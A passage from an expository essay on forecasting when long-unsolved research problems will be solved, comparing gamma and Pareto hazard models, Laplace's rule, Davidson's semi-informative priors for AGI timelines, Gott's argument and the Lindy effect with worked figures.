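Statisticians call this the Lomax or Pareto Type II distribution, which is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at time zero. Once t is much larger than β, the survival function is almost exactly proportional to 1/t^α.

The effective hazard is therefore

h(t) = α / (β + t).

Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by the same exp(−λt), so the forecaster's updated beliefs follow another gamma distribution, with α unchanged and β increased by one for each unsolved year, to β + t. Its variance is α/(β + t)², which equals the rate at which the hazard falls, in agreement with the variance result.

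With α = 1 and β = 20, the hazard falls from 5% a year at the start to 2.5% at year 20 and 1.7% at year 40. For the 20-year-old problem, β has grown to 40, so it has a 40/50 chance of staying open for another 10 years. Its chance of being solved is 20% in the next 10 years and 33.3% in the next 20.

### What α and β mean

The shape parameter α measures how sure the forecaster is of the rate. The rate's standard deviation divided by its average is 1/√α. At α = 1, a forecaster whose average rate is 5% gives an 80% probability to the range from 0.5% to 11.5%. At α = 4, that range narrows to 2.2% to 8.4%. At α = 100, the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, so the forecaster nearly knows the rate.

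The other number, β, is the time the hazard takes to fall to half its starting value. A more confident forecaster has a larger β for the same average rate. With an average of 5% and α = 4, β is 80, so the hazard would fall to 2.5% after 80 years of failure.

The gamma distribution's parameters act like a record of α successes in β years. Each year without a solution adds one to β. If the event could happen more than once, as an earthquake can, each occurrence would add one to α, because Bayes' rule would multiply the weight on each possible rate λ by λ.

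Failure alone never changes α, so the forecaster's relative uncertainty stays the same however long the problem remains open. In the two-rate example, by contrast, the forecaster eventually became certain of the slow rate and the hazard levelled off. A gamma distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, so there is always a slower rate for the forecaster to move toward.

The value of α also determines how much weight lies near zero. As the rate approaches zero, the weights grow without limit if α is below 1, level off if it is exactly 1, and shrink to nothing if it is above 1. Only low rates fit a very long record of failure, so the forecast eventually depends mainly on this part of the distribution. Once the elapsed time is much longer than β, the median remaining wait is about 0.4 times the elapsed time at α = 2, equal to it at α = 1, and three times as long at α = ½. Ord's uniform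 range of decay rates is flat near zero, like a gamma distribution with α = 1, so its hazard also approached 1/t.

A gamma distribution is convenient but can describe someone's beliefs poorly. The forecaster who thought rates of 10% and 0.5% equally likely had an average of 5.25%. The gamma distribution with the same average and variance has α = 1.22 and β = 23.3. After 20 years without a solution, it gives a 22.4% chance over the next 10 years, but the correct figure for that forecaster was 12.5%. The gamma figure is higher because the distribution still puts substantial weight on middling rates such as 3%, which the forecaster had ruled out.

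### A formula that joins the models

The forecast formula gives the chance of a solution in the next H years as 1 − ((β + t0)/(β + t0 + H))^α. A forecaster often has a view of the current hazard but not of β. Writing h0 for the current hazard α/(β + t0), and so replacing β + t0 with α/h0, gives

P = 1 − (1 + h0H/α)^(−α).

The formula 1 − (1 + h0H/α)^(−α) doesn't include the elapsed time or β, because the current hazard h0 already reflects them. As α grows, the formula approaches the exponential model's 1 − exp(−h0H). The single parameter α therefore sets the uncertainty about the rate, which is great when α is small and vanishes as α goes to infinity.

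The effect of α depends on what the forecaster holds fixed while changing it. The next table applies the formula to the 20-year-old problem in three situations. Each cell gives the figure for the next 10 years, then the figure for the next 20.

| α | Hazard is 5% a year now | Average rate was 5% a year at the start | Chance of a solution in the first 20 years was 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.0% / 33.1% | 8.1% / 13.7% | 7.1% / 12.2% |
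| 0.5 | 29.3% / 42.3% | 13.4% / 22.5% | 9.4% / 16.6% |
| 1 | 33.3% / 50.0% | 20.0% / 33.3% | 11.1% / 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% / 55.6% | 26.5% / 43.8% | 12.2% / 22.2% |
| 4 | 37.6% / 59.0% | 31.7% / 51.8% | 12.8% / 23.5% |
| Known rate | 39.3% / 63.2% | 39.3% / 63.2% | 13.4% / 25.0% |

Given the current hazard h0, α affects only how far the hazard will fall between now and the horizon H. For small h0H, the gamma forecast is lower than the exponential one by about (h0H)²/(2α). At a current hazard of 1% a year, the ten-year chance is 9.1% under the gamma model with α = 1 and 9.5% under the exponential model, so the choice of model hardly matters.

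If only the average rate at the start is fixed, α also determines how much the forecaster has learned from 20 years of failure. Its effect is then much larger, and the ten-year forecasts range from 8.1% to 39.3%.

The last column is for a forecaster who knows from a record of similar problems that people solved a quarter of them within 20 years. At α = 1, this implies β = 60 and a current hazard of 1.25% a year. Changing α now also changes β, since the pair must still reproduce the 25%. The ten-year forecasts therefore stay between 7.1% and 13.4%, and a forecaster with data of this kind does not need a precise value of α.

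### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

Many forecasters divide time into separate trials, such as calendar years, instead of treating it as continuous. The unknown is then the chance of success in each trial, which lies between 0 and 1, and the beta distribution replaces the gamma. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, used this approach to estimate when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

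Davidson describes the starting beliefs with a first-trial probability p and a number of virtual successes v. The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Virtual successes are imaginary past successes, and the more of them the forecaster assumes, the less each real failure changes the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/p + n).

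This has the same form as the gamma hazard α/(β + t), with v in place of α and v/p in place of β. The waiting times follow a beta-geometric distribution. With an unlimited number of virtual successes, the chance stays at p, which is the discrete-time version of the exponential model.

Laplace's rule of succession is the special case v = 1 and p = ½. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every chance of success per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures.

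Davidson first applies Laplace's rule to AGI. He dates serious work on AI from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 yearly failures, and the chance for the next year was 1/66. There were 16 years to go until the end of 2036. The chance that all 16 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 65/81, which leaves a 19.8% chance of AGI by 2036. (The product as Davidson prints it ends at 81/82, one factor too many, but his rounded result of 20% is right.)

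He then argues that this figure is too high because Laplace's rule gives implausibly high chances of early success. Someone applying it in 1956 would have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. People knew before work on AI began that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves that knowledge out, so only the lack of success so far lowers its estimate for the next year.

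Davidson's remedy is a lower first-trial probability. His central value for AGI is 1/300 a year. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next H trials simplifies to

H / (1/p − 1 + n + H).

For AGI by 2036 this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, which matches his figure. The gamma formula with α = 1 and β = 299 years gives exactly the same value.

The 64 years of failure contribute little to this result, because a forecaster who expected a problem to take centuries is not surprised when it is still open after 64 years. At a known rate of 1/300 a year, the chance of a solution over 16 years would be 5.2%, so the failures lower it by only one percentage point. Under Laplace's rule, they lower it from near certainty to 20%.

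Evidence therefore matters most for the first-trial probability, and Davidson considers his own weak. He looks mainly at ambitious technologies that an established scientific field has set out to build. A value of 1/300 gives such a field a 25% chance of success in its first century, which he regards as a conservative estimate. He prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which lead to forecasts between 1.5% and 8.9% for 2036. Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is his forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have led to a forecast of 15.4%.

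Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 50 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. He finds 1/600 too low, because 50 years of failure should not surprise anyone who began at 1/100. He also thinks using ten virtual successes changes the estimate too little. After 100 failures the chance would still be 1/110, although a true chance of 1/100 would produce 100 straight failures only about 37% of the time. He settles on values between ½ and 1.

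This is a judgement about how uncertain to be, and it would differ for a problem that closely resembled many others. The choice of v makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. With p = 1/300, reducing v from 1 to ½ lowers the AGI forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. With p = 1/100, the forecast falls from 8.9% to 6.4%, but Davidson points out that most of this difference disappears if the forecaster also adjusts p to keep the same chance of success over the first century.

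The date when work began also matters less than it does under Laplace's rule. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 20% to 43% under that rule, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% with p = 1/300. Davidson notes that if each has one virtual success, someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures holds the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none, and both will respond the same way to further failures. A forecaster who is unsure when work began can therefore adjust p instead of the date.

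The number of years is a bad measure of effort when the start date is very early. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, there have been almost 7,000 failures, and the forecast drops to 0.2%. Davidson weights each earlier year by how much technology advanced in it, which reduces the time before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 modern years and gives 3.1%. He also tries counting trials by the growth in total research effort or in computing power. Because he expected both to grow quickly, his central estimates rise to 8% and 15%. In 2021 he combined these approaches into an overall estimate of 8%. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI, so he offered the estimate only as a starting point for a forecast.

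Like the exponential model with a known rate, these distributions do not allow for a problem that has no solution. Davidson corrects for this by giving impossibility some initial probability. If that probability starts at 20% and p = 1/300, it rises to 23% by the end of 2020, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With p = 1/10, it rises to 67%, because a higher p makes the lack of success so far less likely if the problem is solvable. In the running example with α = 1 and β = 20, an initial 20% probability of impossibility lowers the ten-year chance of a solution from 20% to 13.3%.

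For a problem that has been open for 20 years, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a 32.3% chance of a solution in the next 10 years and 48.8% in the next 20. Davidson's central values for AGI would give 3.0% and 5.9%. Both calculations use one virtual success and the same 20 failures, so the whole difference comes from the first-trial probability. Davidson's values are equivalent to starting with 299 years of failure, and 20 more years are far too few to outweigh that starting belief.

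### Why the length of a trial matters

Laplace's rule has another defect when it is applied to elapsed time rather than to a series of distinct attempts. The forecaster has to choose arbitrarily whether a trial lasts a month, a year or a decade, and the answer depends on that choice.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and finds a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten failed yearly trials and finds 11/21, or 52.4%. Their answers differ because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so the first seismologist began with a 50% chance of an earthquake per decade and the second with a 50% chance per year.

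If each trial lasts d years, Laplace's rule gives the chance of a solution in the next H years as

H / (t0 + H + d).

This is the gamma forecast with α = 1 and β = d. A forecaster who picks a trial length is therefore also choosing β, probably unintentionally.

| Length of a trial (d) | Chance in the first 10 years, before any failures | At year 20, chance in next 10 years | At year 20, chance in next 20 years |
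|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 years | 83.3% | 31.3% | 47.6% |
| 1 year | 90.9% | 32.3% | 48.8% |
| 1 month | 99.2% | 33.2% | 49.9% |

The choice of trial length matters most when there is little or no record. By year 20, one-year and one-month trials give nearly the same forecasts, because 20 years is much longer than either.

In Davidson's framework, the problem disappears if the forecaster bases the first-trial probability, p, on evidence. Someone who thinks a research problem has a 10% chance of being solved in its first 20 years will choose a p about twelve times smaller for monthly trials than for yearly ones. There are twelve times as many monthly trials, so the two changes cancel.

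### The time-invariant rule and its added success

Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that can be applied mechanically, without such evidence. They work in continuous time and ask what weights a forecaster should put on the possible values of λ when they know only that it is positive. They argue that the weights should have the same form whether the forecaster measures time in days or years. This leads to weights proportional to 1/λ, which make λ equally likely to lie between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100% a year. Changing the unit of time multiplies every rate by the same number, so the weights stay proportional to 1/λ.

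These weights do not add up to a finite total, because there are infinitely many such ranges above and below. Statisticians call them an improper prior. Bayes' rule can still produce usable beliefs from an improper prior if the data rule out the extremes. Formally, weights of 1/λ are a gamma distribution with α and β both zero. After s occurrences in t0 years, α is s and β is t0, so the chance of no further occurrence in the next H years is

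(t0 / (t0 + H))^s.

The formula works well for events that repeat. Using the last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil find a 38% chance that 7.5 years will pass without another. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%, mainly because it adds a virtual success, which a record of only three earthquakes is too short to outweigh.

The formula fails for an open research problem, which has s = 0. Anything to the power of zero is 1, so the formula gives a 0% chance of a solution over any horizon, as maximum likelihood did. Twenty years without a solution rule out very high rates but not very low ones, so infinite weight remains on rates close to zero.

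Sevilla and Erdil fix the formula by adding one virtual success. The chance that the problem stays open is then t0/(t0 + H), and the chance that it is solved is H/(t0 + H). For the 20-year-old problem, this gives a 33.3% chance of a solution within 10 years and 50% within 20, the same as Ord's wide uniform range of rates.

There are two justifications for adding one success. The first is that as the trials in Laplace's rule get shorter, d shrinks to zero and the forecast approaches H/(t0 + H). The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to predictions that shorter computer programs can produce. The programs considered here print k zeros, for k periods without success, followed by ones forever. A standard way of encoding k gives each program a weight of about 1/k², which again leads to a chance of t0/(t0 + H) that the problem stays open.

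Neither argument shows that the number to add must be one. In the first argument, the one comes from Laplace's assumption that all chances per trial are equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, has half a virtual success, and shrinking its trials gives an α of ½ instead of 1. The second argument depends on how k is encoded. A more compact code would give long waits more weight, which would lower the forecast.

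The original requirement that the unit of time should not matter does not determine v, the number of virtual successes, either. When β is zero, the chance of a solution within a horizon H is 1 − (t0/(t0 + H))^v, where t0 is the elapsed time. This depends only on v and the ratio of H to t0, so every value of v meets the requirement. For the 20-year-old problem, the forecasts vary widely with v.

| Virtual successes added | Effective hazard at year 20 | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
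|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 18.4% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 55.6% | 75.0% |

The added success also removes much of the neutrality that made the 1/λ weights attractive. Like a real success, it multiplies every weight by λ, so all rates get equal weight. The range from 10% to 100% a year then has ten times the weight of the range from 1% to 10%, and a hundred times the weight of the range from 0.1% to 1%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely, and they warn against the rule when there is good reason to expect a long wait. There is often such a reason when a research problem is hard.

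They also point out that if the forecaster adds a success only when there has been none, records with no successes and with one success lead to the same forecast. They recommend adding a success in every case, which removes this inconsistency but makes the rule more optimistic about events that have already happened.

The rule is least reliable for new problems. It would give a problem posed yesterday a 99.7% chance of being solved within a year, compared with 0.3% for a forecaster with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300. The two forecasts converge only after several centuries without a solution. At year 20 the rule's 33.3% still depends mostly on the added virtual success, although the same figure follows from Gott's argument about when an observer happens to look, which does not involve rates.

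## Fixed but unknown difficulty as another source of Pareto curves

In the models so far, a problem is solved at a random time. If its solution rate is 5% a year, it may be solved in its first year or its hundredth. Threshold models remove this randomness by giving each problem a fixed amount of required work and treating it as solved as soon as people have done that much. The forecaster is uncertain only about the amount. Although these models contain no solution rate, the effective hazard can still fall roughly as one over the elapsed time.

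### A fixed amount of work

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gives each problem a difficulty D. Total effort below D achieves nothing, and total effort of D solves the problem completely. He has in mind one-off questions, such as the Goldbach conjecture in number theory or how to build an economical fusion reactor, for which nobody can estimate the necessary work even to within a factor of ten. He contrasts these with giving a laptop to every child, which is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well.

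If effort is steady, we can measure the required effort, D, in years. A forecaster who knew that D was 45 years would see no chance of a solution before year 45 and be certain of one then. The hazard rate declines because the forecaster doesn't know D. Suppose D is equally likely to be 5, 15, 45, 135 or 405 years. If the problem is still unsolved after 5 years, four values remain, so the chance of a solution in the next 10 years is 1 in 4, or an average of 2.5% a year. After 15 years without a solution, the chance is 1 in 3 over the next 30 years, or 1.1% a year. After 45 years, it is 1 in 2 over the next 90, or 0.6% a year. Ruling out a value makes the next one more likely to be correct, but the wait to reach it triples each time, so the average chance per year falls.

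If researchers could forget everything and start the same problem again, a constant hazard rate would give a different solution date each time, while a fixed difficulty threshold would give the same date. Nobody can run this experiment, so the record of a single problem cannot show which model is right. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a fixed difficulty is a simplification, because some resources are more useful than others and researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he expects that allowing for this would not change the forecasts much.

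### The log-uniform prior

To turn the threshold model into a forecast, Cotton-Barratt spreads the weight evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 years as between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. It needs a smallest plausible difficulty x and a largest one y. For any amount of work z between them, the chance of success by that point is

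ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Every doubling of the total work therefore adds the same chance of success. After z years without a solution, the forecaster rules out all values of D below z and rescales the rest. The lower limit x drops out, and the effective hazard is

h(z) = 1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

The chance of a solution in the next H years is ln((z + H)/z) / ln(y/z). For the 20-year-old problem with an upper limit of 1,000 years, the hazard is 1.28% a year. The chance of a solution is 10.4% in the next 10 years and 17.7% in the next 20. The median solution date is year 141, or 121 years from now.

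| Upper limit y (years) | Effective hazard at year 20 | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years | Year in which the hazard starts to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.11% | 25.2% | 43.1% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1.28% | 10.4% | 17.7% | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 3,679 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.46% | 3.7% | 6.4% | about 368,000 |

The hazard falls until z reaches y/e, about 37% of the upper limit, and then rises. With y at 1,000 years, it reaches a minimum of 0.27% a year in year 368 and exceeds 1% again by year 900. It rises because the forecaster is certain that D does not exceed y, so all the remaining probability lies in an ever smaller range. Few people are certain of such a sharp limit. Cotton-Barratt presents the flat distribution as a rough approximation to a smooth, single-peaked curve, and in his illustration it stays within about a factor of two of that curve over the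 central range.

He also suggests a test for whether a forecaster is ignorant enough to use this prior. Before work begins, the forecaster should put no more than 30% of the probability on any range from X to 10X. A log-uniform distribution passes only if its upper limit is at least 2,150 times its lower limit, so an upper limit of 1,000 years requires a lower limit of less than six months.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the guess at y matters little because it enters only through a logarithm. He thinks it could rarely change the value of working on a problem by more than a factor of ten. Raising y a thousandfold, from 1,000 to a million years, cuts the ten-year forecast only to about a third of its former value. But a factor of three matters a lot to someone who wants a probability, and lowering y from 1,000 to 100 years more than doubles the forecast.

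The follow-up adds a factor p, the probability that work up to the limit y will succeed, which allows for problems with no solution. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times the total so far. The formula above would then give the next doubling of total spending a 7.5% chance of success.

He also considers funding that grows exponentially. If total work grows by 5% a year, the total for the 20-year-old problem will reach the upper limit, 50 times its present level, in 80 years. The prior gives equal weight to equal growth factors, so as seen from today, the solution has the same 1.25% chance of coming in each of those 80 years. The chance of a solution within ten years rises to 12.5%, and within 20 years to 24.9%. Although the chance seen from today is the same for every year, the hazard rises while the problem stays open, and will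 have doubled to 2.5% a year if there is still no solution in 40 years.

### The Pareto alternative

Cotton-Barratt compares this log-uniform prior with a Pareto distribution for D, under which the effective hazard is α/z. The log-uniform hazard has the same form, with 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. If y is 1,000 years, 1/ln(y/z) is 0.26 at year 20, 0.62 at year 200 and 1 at year 368. The log-uniform model therefore behaves like a Pareto curve whose shape parameter slowly increases.

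He finds it easier to estimate an upper limit by introspection than a shape parameter, and comparing the two supports him. A forecaster with a log-uniform prior would have to set the upper limit y at 54 years to get the 5% hazard that a Pareto curve with α = 1 gives at year 20. Many people might accept α = 1 as a neutral default, but fewer would claim to know that a problem cannot take more than 54 years.

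Both curves can be badly wrong over short periods. They always give some chance of a solution in the next minute, though people can often see that none is close. Cotton-Barratt remarks that nobody expects an extra $100 today to solve fusion. Knowledge about part of the task also changes the shape of the distribution. If a problem includes a routine stage that takes 1,000 units of work, D cannot be less than 1,000, and its values may bunch just above that. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the distribution has a spike there, because that method will solve the problem even if nobody finds a shortcut.

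### Why a log-uniform prior needs an upper limit

A forecaster who knows nothing about a problem's scale might want to leave out the upper limit and give every order of magnitude the same weight. The prior density is then proportional to 1/D for all D. Ruling out values below 20 years leaves the area under 1/D from 20 to infinity. That area is infinite because each tenfold range, such as 20 to 200 or 200 to 2,000, contributes ln 10, so the weights can't be rescaled to add up to 1.

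The ten-year forecast is ln(1.5)/ln(y/20), where y is the upper limit, so it shrinks toward zero as y grows. It shrinks slowly, and even a limit of 1 followed by 100 zeros leaves a forecast of 0.2%. With no upper limit, the total area is infinite and any finite horizon covers only a finite part of it, so the forecast is zero. The 1/λ weights behind the time-invariant Laplace rule fail in the same way on an unsolved problem.

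A slightly steeper prior avoids the failure. If the density is proportional to 1/D^(1+α) with any α above zero, the area beyond 20 years is finite, and the updated beliefs follow a Pareto curve with shape parameter α. Ignorance of scale does not determine α, just as it does not determine the number of virtual successes in the time-invariant rule. Cotton-Barratt says he does not see how to infer α from first principles and hopes to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems.

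### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott obtained α = 1 from an argument about when an observer happens to look. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing was special about the date of his visit, so Gott put a 50% chance on it falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. He therefore predicted with 50% confidence that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

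Gott's rule gives the same forecasts as the time-invariant Laplace rule. For the 20-year-old problem, both give a 33.3% chance of a solution within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20. The 95% interval for the remaining wait runs from six months to 780 years.

Ord explains how this follows from the log-uniform prior, which is proportional to 1/T, where T is the total time a problem stays open. If the present is a random moment in that time, a problem that stays open for 400 years is a tenth as likely to be in its 20th year now as one that stays open for 40, because it has ten times as many years it could be in. Gott therefore multiplies each weight by another 1/T. The new weights, 1/T², add up to a finite total above 20 years, unlike the original weights, and give a Pareto curve with α = 1.

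Caves recounts Buch's objection that the rule is unreasonable because its prior has an infinite total. Gott replied that only the updated weights need a finite total. Caves agrees with Gott but rejects the extra factor of 1/T. If someone learns that a problem is still open 20 years after it began, that observation was certain for every duration T above 20 years and impossible for every T below. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore removes the shorter durations and leaves the relative weights of the longer ones unchanged.

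*Predicting future duration from present age*, a second paper by Caves (2008), sets out the random-moment argument in full and shows where the factor disappears. Suppose people pose two problems every year, one that will take 40 years to solve and one that will take 400. At any date, 40 of the shorter problems and 400 of the longer ones are open. A random open problem is therefore ten times as likely to be a long one as a short one, but a long one is only a tenth as likely as a short one to be in its 20th year. The two effects cancel, since exactly one open problem of each kind is in its 20th year. Gott's rule includes only the second effect.

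A defender of Gott could answer that the 1/T prior describes problems already open at a random date, and so already includes the first effect. The reweighting is then correct, but this amounts to assuming that the durations of newly posed problems have a density proportional to 1/T², which is already a Pareto curve with α = 1. In Caves's analysis, once the age is known, the forecast depends only on the prior and not on the randomness of the moment. He recommends Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

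His examples show how badly the rule does when a time scale is available. It gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. In 1996, Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule implied a 10% chance of a win by 2005. Caves gets 26% by giving each of 30 teams the same chance every year, and the White Sox did win in 2005. One win is weak evidence for his estimate, but Caves used relevant information that the rule leaves out.

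Gott's own tests look more favourable. Ord reports that 44 Broadway plays were running on the day Gott's article appeared, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their 95% intervals. The intervals held for 94% of 313 world leaders too. Ord also shows why such success is weak evidence. If people estimate every year that a thing's remaining life equals its age, half of the estimates over its life will be too high and half too low, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. This is true even of human lives, although the estimates are absurd for babies and the very old. Balanced errors across all ages therefore don't show that the estimate is good at any particular age.

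### Problems that people ask about because they are urgent

The publication date of an astrophysics article had nothing to do with the Broadway plays, so it fell at an effectively random point in each play's run. People rarely choose a research problem so impartially. They often ask about a problem because it has become urgent, and the effect on Gott's argument depends on why it became urgent.

The urgency may come from progress, such as new methods that make an old problem look approachable. Forecasters will then mostly ask about a problem near the end of its unsolved life. As a simple case, suppose the chance of someone asking at a given age is proportional to that age. The extra weight is then 1/T² instead of 1/T, which gives a Pareto curve with α = 2. The chance of a solution to the 20-year-old problem rises to 55.6% in 10 years and 75% in 20.

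For a fashionable new problem, questions may instead cluster near the beginning. If interest declines steadily to zero over the problem's unsolved life, the same calculation gives an 11.1% chance of a solution within ten years and 25% within twenty. With the same vague prior and 20 years, the ten-year forecast can range from 11% to 56% depending on when people tend to ask.

A problem can also become urgent for reasons outside the research. An epidemic, for example, may suddenly make an old question about a virus important, however close researchers are to an answer. The date of asking is then unrelated to the problem's total life, and the problem would still be open on that date for any T above 20 years. This gives no reason for extra weighting, so the forecaster is left with the log-uniform prior and needs an upper limit or other information about scale. Alignment resembles this case to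 the extent that people ask about it because AI systems have become more capable, rather than because alignment research has advanced.

### Mean and median versions of the Lindy effect

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect. Ord traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers. In Mandelbrot's version, a person's collected works will continue, on average, for as long as they already have. The writer Nassim Taleb expects a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40. Both describe the mean remaining time. Ord notes that others state the effect for the median, as Gott's rule does.

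*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the curve that the mean version requires. The mean remaining time at age t is the area under the survival function beyond t, divided by S(t). Setting this equal to a constant a times the age and differentiating gives a hazard of (1 + 1/a)/t, so the survival function is a Pareto curve with α = 1 + 1/a. If the mean remaining time equals the age, a is 1 and α is 2. For the median version, the survival function must halve whenever the age doubles, so it is proportional to 1/t and α is 1.

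| Assumption | α | Median remaining wait at year 20 | Mean remaining wait | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait equals age | 2 | 8.3 years | 20 years | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Median wait equals age | 1 | 20 years | Infinite | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Random walk to a barrier | ½ | 60 years | Infinite | 18.4% | 29.3% |

The two versions cannot both hold, because a few very long waits pull the mean of a Pareto curve above its median. For a problem that has been open for 20 years, if the mean remaining wait is 20 years, the median is 8.3 years, and if the median is 20 years, the mean is infinite. Someone who says that such a problem "should take another 20 years" could therefore mean a 75% chance of a solution in that time if they are referring to the mean, or a 50% chance if they are referring to the median.

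Ord considers the median version more flexible, since it can describe a Pareto curve with any positive α, while the mean version works only for α above 1. He accepts that the mean could be infinite, since nobody ever observes a mean directly, but he worries that it would then depend entirely on waits far longer than any in the data. The median is much less sensitive to such waits.

The last row of the table comes from a mechanism that Ord credits to Taleb. Every item starts with the same level of health, which then moves up or down at random, and the item ends when its health reaches a fixed minimum. In research, reaching that minimum would correspond to solving the problem, and the field would wander toward and away from the solution with no overall progress. A problem that has stayed open for a long time has probably wandered far from its solution, so the hazard rate falls. This model gives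 lower forecasts than either version of the Lindy effect.

### Fallenstein and Mennen's three arguments

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a Pareto curve for when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, rather than when they would achieve it. They compared that point to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their description of what they wanted to predict.

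An AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography lists three arguments for the curve: dimensional analysis, stable distributions, and Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate. The usual form of each argument leads to a Pareto curve, but the arguments differ on α.

Dimensional analysis treats the elapsed time as the only time scale a forecaster has. As with the time-invariant rule, this allows any positive α.

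Stable distributions arise when many independent random amounts are added. If the amounts vary so widely that their variance is infinite, the total has a Pareto-like tail with α below 2. A research project might fit this description if its many steps differed enormously in length, so that the longest took most of the time. Cotton-Barratt similarly remarks that a single sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty. If the steps varied less, the total would approach a normal distribution, whose hazard rate rises. The argument therefore requires evidence that the steps are so unequal.

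Laplace's rule gives α = 1 because it assumes one virtual success, as the gamma model did. It also assumes that the success rate is constant but unknown, so luck affects when the problem is solved, unlike in the threshold model.

The same abstract gives a 13% chance that taxiing begins within 30 years and a 20% chance that it begins between 40 and 90 years from the forecast. These figures cannot both come from one Pareto curve, because if the chance over the first 30 years is 13%, a hazard that never rises allows at most about 17% for the later period. The 13% figure alone fits a Pareto curve with an α of about 0.33, counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. An α of 1 would give 34%.

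According to MIRI, Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For the 20-year-old problem, a Pareto curve with α = 1 has a median wait of 20 years and gives a one-third chance of a solution within 10 years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 8 years gives only a one-tenth chance. But the Pareto curve also gives a one-third chance that the wait will exceed 40 years, compared with less than 1% for the normal distribution, so it also increases the value of plans for a very long wait.

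Cotton-Barratt's essay also appeared on an online forum, credited to the Global Priorities Project. A reader there asked why anyone should expect difficulties to follow a Pareto distribution, and whether they had done so for any set of solved problems. Cotton-Barratt gave no example. He replied that he had not really been defending the Pareto distribution, that Fallenstein and Mennen gave fuller reasons for it, and that he would apply his own model to real examples later.

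The reply is reasonable if the curve only describes what an ignorant forecaster should believe. Ord distinguishes this epistemic Lindy effect from an empirical one, which appears in observed lifetimes, and notes that experiments cannot really refute the epistemic kind. But a forecaster who wants to know how often a 33.3% forecast comes true needs data, and so does anyone choosing α. Data from solved problems alone would be biased, because they exclude every problem whose D exceeds the work done so far. Fitting a Pareto curve to them without correcting for this would overestimate α.

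## Solution rates that really rise or fall

In the mixture and threshold models, the effective hazard falls as the forecaster learns from failure, while the problem itself stays the same. In real research, the solution rate itself can also change. It can rise when a partial result brings the answer closer or better tools speed up the work, and fall when researchers run out of ideas or leave. These changes can outweigh what the forecaster learns from years of failure.

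### Separating the two changes

Suppose a problem's solution rate at time t is λ × g(t). The forecaster doesn't know the constant λ, but does know the factor g(t), which describes how conditions change. If the number of equally productive researchers doubles, so does g. The effective hazard is then

h(t) = g(t) × E[λ given no solution by t].

The average of λ can only fall as years pass without a solution, but g can rise or fall. The general form of the variance result is that the effective hazard's rate of change equals the average rate of change of the possible hazards, minus the variance of those hazards.

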